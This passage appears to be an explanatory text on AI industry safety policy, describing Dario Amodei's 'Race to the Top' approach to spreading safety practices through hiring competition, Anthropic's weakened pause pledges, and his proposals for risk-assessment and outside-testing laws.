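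Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a first-hand account of how competition for staff can fund safety, but Amodei has an interest in Anthropic's reputation and doesn't say how much his competitors spent as a result.

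A company under pressure can also compromise its mission. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* but was among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause. In the same essay, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI development.
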